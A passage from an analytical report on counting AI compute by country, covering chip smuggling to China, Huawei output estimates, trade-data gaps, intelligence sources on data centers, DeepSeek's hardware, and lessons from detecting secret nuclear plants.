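As the Abilene site showed, knowing who owns chips is not enough to tell who uses them. Google, for example, divides its chips among its own AI research, its other products and its cloud customers.

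Smuggling changes who has the chips without adding to the number that exist. Nvidia has already reported the revenue from smuggled chips, so they are in the world total, but Epoch AI leaves them out of its figure for China. They are probably in the "Other" row or, if the original buyer was a front for somebody else, under the wrong owner.

Customs records provide a rough check on China's share. Epoch AI used them and domestic production figures to estimate that about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 ended up in China. The ownership data puts China's share at 5.5 percent. Adding 660,000 H100e, Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, would raise this to about 9 percent. The two methods cover different periods, so the match may be partly luck.

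### Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers

Counting production works well for most of the world because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. Such a chip combines processor dies, etched onto silicon wafers, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed them data. A process called advanced packaging joins the two. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processor dies and dominates the packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory at scale, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates how much memory and how much of TSMC's wafers and packaging each leading chip designer uses. These estimates offer a second way to check figures based on revenue.

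Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not make frontier AI chips today because it would be too large and complex. But China does not need one, since it does not have to report what its public factories make. Nvidia chips bound for China cross a border and appear in Nvidia's accounts, while Huawei chips can go from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data center without any export record, and Huawei does not say how many it sells.

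Epoch AI therefore relies on other analysts for Huawei. For 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis, the brokerage Bernstein and the Chinese news site 36Kr put output of the Ascend 910B at 400,000 to 450,000 chips, but the *Financial Times* reported only 200,000. For 2025, estimates from SemiAnalysis, Bernstein, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department differ even more. The compute figures in the table use Epoch AI's conversion rates of about 0.35 H100e for a 910B and 0.77 for the newer 910C.

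| Estimate for 2025 | 910B chips | 910C chips | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 560,000 H100e |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 H100e |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 H100e |
| Bloomberg | Not given | 300,000 | At least 230,000 H100e |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 of both types together | | 70,000 to 150,000 H100e |

SemiAnalysis and Bernstein disagree by 15 percent about the number of chips but by more than 40 percent about the compute, because they disagree about how many were 910Cs. Epoch AI prefers SemiAnalysis's figure because it is more detailed. Epoch's 90 percent range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e seems too narrow, since it excludes both Bernstein's estimate and the Commerce Department's.

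The Commerce Department may have counted only chips that China makes without foreign parts. Until the United States tightened its controls, Huawei imported memory and TSMC processor dies, so an observer who could trace those parts could work out the maximum number of chips Huawei could finish. As China makes more of the parts itself, this evidence will disappear.

Chips from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, are easier to count because the company is publicly traded. According to its annual report, it sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for other devices and estimates that the remaining 110,000 or so were Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI chip. At 0.26 H100e each, they add up to about 29,000 H100e, a small fraction of Huawei's output.

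Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei in 2024 and 2025 add up to 710,000 H100e, nearly two thirds of China's 1.12 million. Most of the compute attributed to China therefore depends on analysts' estimates that nobody has been able to check against company figures. This uncertainty matters less for comparisons with the United States, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Even if Huawei produced twice as much as expected, its output would be less than 8 percent of Nvidia's.

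### Tracing diverted chips

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later. Smugglers have evaded the rules mainly by diversion, redirecting exported chips from their stated buyer or destination to a prohibited one.

Few people can trace these chips. Grunewald and Fist (2025) point out in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that US companies face criminal penalties only for willful violations, so they have little reason to find out where their chips end up. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces the controls, had just six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Chinese law and an agreement between the two countries reportedly limit its investigations inside China.

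For its April 2026 estimate, Epoch AI collected 12 cases from indictments and news reports. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s in computing power, that alleged smugglers diverted or that went missing. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90 percent of the compute.

Supermicro is an American company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. US prosecutors charged several of its employees with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, identified in the indictment as Company-1. They allege that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers, and that brokers working with the defendants sent most of them on to China. Prosecutors state explicitly in the indictment that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. BIS had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment, so the public learned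 of the case well after the government did.

Epoch AI converted the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, by assuming that half the chips were B200s. Its model uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion because it is uncertain how many of the chips reached China. When Epoch AI published the estimate, courts had not yet ruled on most of the allegations in its database.

The evidence about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, comes from comparing its imports with its inventory. Bloomberg found that the company imported at least $4.6 billion of hardware, including at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, about 50,000 fewer than the company imported. Epoch AI estimates that these 50,000 chips amount to about 111,000 H100e, because most of them appear to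 be Blackwells.

Missing inventory is weaker evidence than an indictment, because the chips could be in storage, in transit or at another site. Epoch AI therefore allows in its model for the possibility that none of them went to China. C4ADS (2026), a research nonprofit in Washington, used corporate records to trace Megaspeed's ownership and found a network of owners who may have ties to China. In September 2026 it described Megaspeed as already under US scrutiny.

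C4ADS also looked for smaller cases in trade records from 2023 to 2025 and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. In Chinese government records it found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. These amounts are far smaller than the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case. Such document searches can show which routes smugglers use, but they miss any chip not named in the paperwork.

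Investigators sometimes obtain more direct evidence. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports on messages that surfaced in smuggling cases.

### How the detection rate drives the estimate

Epoch AI estimates total smuggling from known cases, so it has to assume what share of smuggling becomes known. Its median for that share is about 25 percent. Its 90 percent range is 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note.

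A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on this assumption:

total smuggled = compute in known cases × share that reached China ÷ detection rate

If half of the 282,000 H100e in the known cases reached China, those cases would account for 141,000 H100e. Half is roughly what remains after allowing for false reports (20 percent in Epoch AI's median estimate) and for the doubts about Supermicro and Megaspeed.

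| Detection rate | Total smuggled through 2025 |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1,410,000 H100e |
| 25 percent | 564,000 H100e |
| 60 percent | 235,000 H100e |
| 80 percent | 176,000 H100e |

The highest total is eight times the lowest, although every row uses the same cases. Epoch AI's full model, which repeatedly draws each uncertain input at random, gives a similar result, with a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90 percent range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

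Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its assumed rate partly on detection rates of about 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It expects detection to be higher than for some other smuggled goods, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. That seems reasonable, but two cases make up almost 90 percent of the known total, so the result depends heavily on chance. If journalists had never heard of Megaspeed, the same method would have produced a much lower estimate.

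### Evidence from the resale market

Epoch AI based a second estimate on sales inside China. Selling these chips is legal there, so brokers advertise them and reporters can contact the sellers. The *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops a month later. Some sellers offered dozens of chips, and one described a single order of 2,000.

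Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, and then adds chips that users import without a broker. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each with sales of between 204 and 12,000 chips, and that brokers handle about 82 percent of the trade. Taking the geometric mean of each range gives about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each:

75 × 1,560 ÷ 0.82 = about 143,000 chips

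The top of the range for sales per seller is almost 60 times the bottom. The uncertainty is even greater for 2025, because fewer reports gave the number of sellers. The *Financial Times* found that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of chips in China from April to July of that year, while the United States was blocking sales of the H20. One seller accounted for almost $400 million of that, so Epoch AI allowed for much larger sellers in those months.

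This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90 percent range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then averages the two methods, with more weight on the diversion cases, and gets 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The bottom of the combined range is higher than the bottom of either range alone because averaging usually pairs a low draw from one method with a higher draw from the other. But averaging makes the estimate more reliable only if the two methods' errors are independent. Some of the same sales appear in both sets of evidence, and Epoch AI could not tell how many of the servers that the *Financial Times* found in China came from the alleged Supermicro scheme. The lower limit of 290,000 is therefore probably less certain than it appears.

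Adding this range to the 1.12 million H100e that China bought legally or made itself gives a total of 1.4 million to 2.7 million at the end of 2025. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

### Why the estimates agree

Two other public estimates are fairly close to Epoch AI's. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the think tank CNAS, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI's comparison converts all three to H100e:

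| Estimate | Period | Chips | Compute, with 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 H100e (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 H100e (64,000 to 419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 H100e (176,000 to 565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 H100e (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
| ChinaTalk | Both years | 378,000 | 452,000 H100e (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
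| Epoch AI | Both years | 466,000 | 663,000 H100e (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

Much of the difference between Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's compute estimates comes from their assumptions about chip types. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumes a larger share were H100s.

The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they share inputs. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI's resale model uses the CNAS assumptions about the number of sellers and their sales, and all three rely on many of the same news stories. If those stories overstated the market or missed most of it, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

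Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock added up to about 100,000 H100s as of December 2024. This evidence does not depend on journalists, but they call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may have advertised the same chips, and some sellers may have had no chips.

### Gaps in trade statistics

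Trade statistics can help detect smuggling without relying on journalists or prosecutors. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China.

Such a gap could arise if exporters mislabel servers leaving Malaysia but importers, who have less to fear in China, declare them correctly there. Malaysian customs officers have caught exporters mislabeling servers. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that they intercepted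 another shipment four months later, this one declared as electric components.

If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of AI servers, it would equal about 90,000 H100e at typical H100 server prices, or about 180,000 if the servers contained B200s. Either amount would be well within Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggling.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, found an even larger mismatch with Taiwan. By value, China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of this gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. A server that travels legally from Taiwan to China through Malaysia would produce the same mismatch.

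The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which the United States does not restrict. To separate them from AI servers, Nanos and colleagues divided the value of the Malaysian and Indonesian trade by the number of units. The average was $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs. They put the suspicious trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026. At around $45,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, $11 billion would buy about 240,000 Blackwells, or 600,000 H100e. One year's trade would nearly equal Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 together.

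Nanos and colleagues also use private data to conclude that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 GW have ended up in China. If they mean facility power, that would be at least 1 to 1.5 million H100e. This estimate is higher than Epoch AI's median, but it covers most of 2026, when the trade appears to have grown. Outsiders cannot check the private data, and China could stop publishing the customs figures that reveal the gap.

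### Chips abroad that Chinese companies rent

None of these smuggling estimates includes chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. US rules long allowed most of this use, with some restrictions on the customers and what they did. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized by Fortune (2025). Even a perfect count of the chips inside China would have missed that compute.

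A rented chip can also be counted under different countries. A chip in Malaysia that an American company owns and a Chinese company rents is Malaysian in a count by location, American in a count by owner and Chinese in a count by user. The user matters most to a government worried about a rival's AI program, but is the hardest of the three to identify.

Public sources often don't identify even the company that runs a data center. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, used news articles, government announcements and industry reports to compile a list of 775 data center projects outside the United States. They could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects, which accounted for 36 percent of the total investment value. American companies operated 48 percent by value and Chinese companies 5 percent, though the researchers think the Chinese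 figure is probably too low because so little information is available. An operator's name would also not reveal its customers.

An observer should also distinguish Chinese companies from Chinese models. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services are helping those models spread. But if an American company downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own chips, China gains users without gaining compute.

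On November 19, 2026, the United States began to require licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. License applications could give the US government records of arrangements that it previously had to discover. Other governments would not automatically see those records. The rule also gives tenants that want to avoid it a new reason to rent through front companies.

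The market has already reacted. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. If Chinese companies lose much of their rented compute, they will have more reason to smuggle chips or buy Huawei's. Outsiders would find those chips harder to count than chips rented from a foreign cloud company.

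## Intercepts, cyber intrusion, insiders and public records

Chip counts and satellite images cannot show who uses a cluster or whether it is training a model or serving customers, because these depend on contracts and software. Heat and electricity readings often show little more than whether the cluster is busy.

The people who run a cluster know what it does, and the computers that assign its jobs hold records of them. An observer therefore needs messages, files, testimony or published documents from these sources. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* expects intelligence agencies to start with the people and organizations likely to do forbidden research, as they did with covert weapons programs. They would then use human sources and signals intelligence against them. The paper considers AI research harder to detect than those programs because its only inputs with a notable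 physical footprint are chips and data centers, and it needs relatively few chips.

There is very little public evidence of how well intelligence agencies perform against AI targets, because they keep their successes secret and outsiders can't count what they missed. One apparent failure concerns DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose reasoning model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. In The Washington Times (2025), OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan recalled telling senior US officials that her company was four to six months ahead of its competition. A competitor caught up after five months, but neither OpenAI nor the officials had expected it to be Chinese. The rest of this section relies instead on what outsiders have learned about Chinese AI from public sources and on the record of agencies looking for secret nuclear plants.

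### Messages and network traffic

An agency might learn where a cluster is, when it will start and what it is for by intercepting developers' messages about failed training runs, builders' orders for electrical transformers and suppliers' delivery arrangements. To do so, it needs access to a cable, a radio link, a phone or a company that carries the traffic. Builders and suppliers may be easier targets than the developer, since they serve many customers and may not know that a project is sensitive.

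Encryption hides the content of a message but usually leaves visible who contacted whom, when, and how much data they sent. An analyst can use these records to map a project's staff and suppliers. Encryption also doesn't protect a message on the phone or computer at either end, and encrypted texts have surfaced in several chip-smuggling cases. Financial records might also reveal chip rentals or a burst of hiring, though payments between two companies in the rival's own country may never pass through a foreign bank.

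Traffic into and out of a data center could help to show what it does. A site that serves the public exchanges data with many users, while a site that trains a model in one building needs little contact with the outside. If a developer trains one model across two distant sites, they must exchange updates regularly. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters, the sites exchange a 16-bit update for each one, and they do so every five seconds:

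100 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 5 seconds = 40 gigabytes per second, or 320 gigabits per second

A steady flow of that size between two buildings would be easy to notice, but developers have found ways to reduce it. Clark's *Import AI 398* describes a Google DeepMind method that cuts the traffic about 100-fold with little effect on model quality. The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion parameters this way and only simulated larger ones. If the method worked equally well at 100 billion parameters, the flow would fall to about 3.2 gigabits per second.

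A large site that serves customers could produce the same amount of traffic. If 100,000 H100s each generated 1,000 word fragments a second, at 4 bytes per fragment, they would also send 3.2 gigabits per second. An observer would then have to look at where the data goes, but if the site sent all its traffic through one relay, users' queries would look like an exchange with a single partner.

Baker and colleagues point out that even inspectors who tap the links between chips can use the data they collect only if it is unencrypted or the operator shares the key. A foreign agency would have no agreement with the operator to provide either.

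### Intrusion into company networks

An agency that broke into the operator's network could copy the records that list each job, the chips it used and how long it ran. These records would show how the chips are used more directly than any other outside source. To get in, the agency would need a stolen password, a flaw in the operator's software or an insider's help.

The discovery of a secret reactor in Syria shows how much stolen files can add to satellite imagery. US officials said in April 2008 that they had noticed an unexplained building in the Syrian desert in satellite images by 2005. They became confident that it was a reactor only in 2007, when they received photographs taken inside it. Journalists later reported that Israeli agents had copied the photographs from a Syrian official's computer. Israel destroyed the building that September in Operation Outside the Box. *International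 Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites the operation as a case in which national intelligence supported international controls. It suggests that agencies might similarly look for secret data centers, watch factories that could be converted into data centers, and penetrate foreign militaries and intelligence services to learn of plans to break an AI agreement.

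An operator can remove most remote access by disconnecting a cluster from the internet, though malware can still get in. Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, reached the offline centrifuge controls at Iran's Natanz plant, probably on a USB drive. But isolation makes an intrusion slower and riskier. It is also less disruptive for a secret training project than for a company with customers, so the clusters that most worry a foreign government are also the easiest to isolate.

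Stolen files can also mislead, because a rival that discovers an intrusion can leave it open and plant false records. The rival may also conclude that the intruder is preparing sabotage, since the same access would allow it.

### Sound, vibration and stray signals

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that sometimes contain the data it processes. In 1943, engineers at Bell Telephone noticed that a US military cipher machine caused spikes on an instrument across the room. To convince the Army, they recorded its signals from a building about 25 meters away and recovered roughly three quarters of the secret text, according to a history the US National Security Agency declassified in 2007.

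A data center is a much harder target than one cipher machine because tens of thousands of chips run at once inside metal racks, and their signals blend together. An observer nearby might still notice the chips speeding up and slowing down in unison, which would be evidence of training, but would be very unlikely to recover any data.

Sound travels farther than these signals but reveals less. Outdoors, a machine's noise falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so chillers that produce 85 decibels at 10 meters would produce about 45 at 1 kilometer, close to the background level of a quiet town. A microphone or ground vibration sensor could show when chillers or generators start and whether they run all night. A transformer's hum depends mostly on its voltage, which stays nearly constant, so the hum is a poor guide to how busy the servers are.

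All of these measurements require a person or a hidden device near the site, on land that the rival controls. Distance, walls and metal shielding weaken the signals. Even inspectors with sensors inside the building would find them difficult to interpret. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to work out how to predict a job's physical signature.

### Employees and defectors

An insider can explain what a cluster is for, which no sensor can measure. Baker and colleagues counted the people credited in developers' papers on three models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These counts leave out most of the people who build and maintain the data centers. But a capable developer can be smaller. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek had about 150 staff.

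A simple model shows why the number of people matters. If *n* people know about a project and each has an independent chance *p* of exposing it in a given year, then:

chance that the project stays secret for the year = (1 − p)^n

| People who know | If each has a 0.1 percent chance | If each has a 0.5 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 percent | 78 percent |
| 150 | 86 percent | 47 percent |
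| 287 | 75 percent | 24 percent |
| 1,254 | 29 percent | 0.2 percent |

Nobody knows the value of *p*, and a government can lower it by choosing loyal staff and watching them. The chances are also not independent from person to person, since the same surveillance or scandal would affect everyone. The model is most useful for comparing projects of different sizes under the same conditions.

Researchers disagree about how useful insiders would be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of these methods is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds that people on a secret project may fear what they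 are building, which would give them a motive to report it that workers on ordinary state secrets lack. Even so, it says states may have difficulty detecting such a project.

The most effective programs also depend on the rival's cooperation. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to meet employees regularly in person, so that nobody can tell who reported a violation. A state that has expelled inspectors would not allow this, so foreign agencies would have to rely on defectors, recruited agents and anonymous tips. AI may also reduce the number of potential informants by taking over more of the research, although Baker and colleagues expect people to remain as leaders, builders and maintenance staff.

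Information sometimes leaks without any program to collect it. In July 2026, remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, about the company's reliance on Nvidia chips spread on social media. DeepSeek then suspended a funding round, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*.

### Procurement notices, job advertisements and papers

Public documents can be collected without spying or breaking encryption. Even armed forces publish some of their purchases. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. Both work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose Emerging Technology Observatory published the article.

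These documents are unusually specific about purpose and contain details that satellite images could not have revealed. In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures using DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Another unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system for controlling a group of unmanned vehicles. In July 2024 a unit sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also offer Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

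The documents are much less useful for measuring compute. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware, but they say their data can't show how much the military uses. A request for proposals shows what a unit wanted, and the supplier may never have delivered it. The quantities are also tiny by the standards of AI developers. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and need about as much power as 16 to 24 homes.

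Contracts are better evidence than requests because they name a supplier. The 56 restricted chips mentioned in the previous section come from contracts that Chinese universities and institutes signed between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that buyers often included such chips in large orders with many other products, and that the sellers were often regional firms with no established license to sell Nvidia products. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state institute that publishes China's national computing totals, bought four A100s. One entry, Shanghai Maritime University's tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards, had not yet led to a contract. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reports purchases by universities already under US restrictions.

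Job advertisements can reveal the scale of a company's compute when it does not appear in procurement notices, since companies compete for researchers by offering them compute. Patel and colleagues noted that DeepSeek promised applicants, in its advertisements, access to tens of thousands of chips with no limits on use. Applicants cannot check this claim, so it is weak evidence on its own. Scientific papers are more reliable about individual training runs, because other researchers can compare the stated compute with the size of the model.

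All of these sources depend on the rival's willingness to publish. They work well against organizations with no reason to hide, but a secret project would not issue a tender.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

The dispute over DeepSeek's chips is the best public test of these sources against a single developer. By the time DeepSeek attracted attention in January 2025, it had disclosed training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had made for China with slower links between chips. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Later claims are hard to compare because they measure different things.

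| Date | Source | Claim | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek | 2,048 H800s | One run, for V3 |
| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang | 50,000 H100s | All chips available |
| January 2025 | Patel and colleagues | About 50,000 chips of the H100's generation | All chips available, including those shared with a hedge fund |
| June 2025 | US officials | "Large volumes" of H100s | Chips obtained after export controls began |
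| September 2025 | DeepSeek | 512 H800s, and some A100s | One run, for R1, and its preparation |
| February 2026 | US official | Blackwells, number not given | Chips used for a new model |
| November 2026 | Unemployment Labs | 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells | One run, for V4-Pro |

The two figures of 50,000 probably have a common origin. heise online's *DeepSeek* suggests that Wang may have confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation, which also includes the H800 and the much slower H20. Patel and colleagues listed about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. The remaining 30,000 or so were apparently H20s, some of them still on order. They also reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021. At 8-bit speeds, an H20 is equivalent to about 0.15 H100e and an A100 to about 0.32, so all these chips would total about 28,000 H100e. Wang's figure of 50,000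 H100s is almost 80 percent higher.

DeepSeek's figure for a single run is consistent with a much larger total, because a developer also needs chips for experiments, for earlier and failed versions, and for serving users. In a paper in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek gave the cost of training R1, a reasoning model built on V3, as $294,000 and admitted for the first time that it owned A100s, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. That admission fits what Patel and colleagues had reported about High-Flyer's purchase, but it does not settle whether DeepSeek had H100s. US officials said it did, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

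In January 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) quoted an internal Nvidia report that DeepSeek's V3 needed 2.788 million H800 hours for its full training, which would take 57 days on 2,048 chips. This evidence is less independent than it looks, because the quoted sentence matches the summary of DeepSeek's own V3 paper word for word. Nvidia's staff had probably copied the figure rather than measured it.

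In February 2026 a US official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, and that the chips were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official would not explain how the government knew, according to Arab News. Two months earlier, Nvidia had called the idea of smuggling "far-fetched" (ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*), and outsiders had no way to tell who was right.

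Nine months later, researchers found supporting evidence in the models themselves. Developers begin training with random numbers, which software generates from a starting value called a seed. The arrangement of these numbers depends on how many processor cores the chip has, and faint traces of them survive training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes a search through about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and arrangements for matches to the published weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwells, while older models from the same companies matched the Hopper generation. A search of this size would be expected to produce a match of about 8 standard deviations by chance, and the strongest matches for the six models ranged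 from 49 to 1,385. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

This supports the official's statement about the type of chip but does not confirm the location, because DeepSeek could have produced the same traces on rented Blackwells in another country. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Washington has accused Moonshot of both buying Blackwells and renting time on foreign clouds. The traces also identify only the chips on which a developer started a model. Unemployment Labs infers that the rest of the training used the same hardware.

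Unemployment Labs also estimated the size of each training run from the model's size and the amount of training data. The estimate for V3 is 2,000 to 2,500 chips, consistent with the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. For the newer models, the best estimates range from about 500 to 3,000 Blackwells running for two to three months. Even 3,000 Blackwells provide only about 7,600 H100e and need less than 10 MW, so some of China's leading models could have been trained on clusters too small for Clymer's classifier to detect reliably.

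Almost two years of leaks, disclosures, official statements and forensic work have established which chips DeepSeek used for particular models, and roughly how many. The total number of chips it controls is still unknown. The forensic method also requires published weights, which a secret military project would not release.

### How hidden enrichment plants came to light

Intelligence agencies have a longer and better documented record of detecting secret nuclear plants. The closest comparison to data centers is enrichment plants, which raise the share of the uranium isotope that reactors and bombs need. They hold rows of identical machines, called centrifuges, in an ordinary-looking hall or a tunnel. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects declared nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

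| Plant | Start of work | Public disclosure | Time between them | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran | 2001 | August 2002 | 8 to 20 months | An exiled opposition group |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | About 2 to 3.5 years | Iran, then three Western governments |
| Yongbyon, North Korea | April 2009 | November 2010 | 19 months | North Korea, to American visitors |

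The public learned of the Natanz site from the National Council of Resistance of Iran, which had sources inside the country. The council named the site at a press conference in Washington but described it as a plant for making nuclear fuel. In December 2002 a private research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, published satellite images and identified it as a probable enrichment plant. US agencies had reportedly been watching it already. When the IAEA's director visited in February 2003, Iran had installed more than 100 centrifuges. It later admitted that its centrifuge program was 18 years old. Outsiders had thus missed the smaller, earlier work for most of two decades but exposed the large building fairly soon.

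The discovery of Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment plant near Qom, is the agencies' clearest success. American, British and French intelligence had followed the tunnels there for several years. US officials said that early in construction the site could have had several uses, so they waited until they were confident that it was for enrichment. Iran apparently learned that the plant had been discovered, and on September 21, 2009, it told the IAEA that it was building an enrichment plant. The three governments announced their findings four days later. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges but had not yet enriched any uranium.

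In November 2010, North Korea showed a uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, and two Stanford colleagues. It said the plant contained 2,000 centrifuges. North Korea had installed them after expelling inspectors in April 2009, in an existing building at a complex that satellites regularly photographed. Since 2002 the United States had accused North Korea of pursuing enrichment, but in 2007 an intelligence official told Congress that the agencies had only moderate confidence that the program still existed. The agencies were right about the program, but no government had publicly identified the plant before the visit.

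### Iraq in 2002

Agencies can also wrongly conclude that a program exists. In October 2002 a US National Intelligence Estimate concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The main physical evidence was Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely for rockets, and they were right. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991. The agencies had also claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, relying heavily on a single Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence would not let the Americans question. He later admitted he had invented the story.

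The agencies had missed most of a real Iraqi nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War, which made them more willing to believe the worst. Giving inspectors access did not prevent the error either. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and in March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program, but the United States invaded later that month.

Evidence about AI is at least as ambiguous as the aluminum tubes. An order for thousands of chips and liquid-cooled racks could be for a secret training project, but also for a bank or a weather service. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* reasonably says that even weak or unreliable signals can usefully prompt further investigation. Relying on such signals is safe if the next step is an inspection, but a government that has no access and is considering sabotage may never get stronger evidence.

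### How well the nuclear comparison fits

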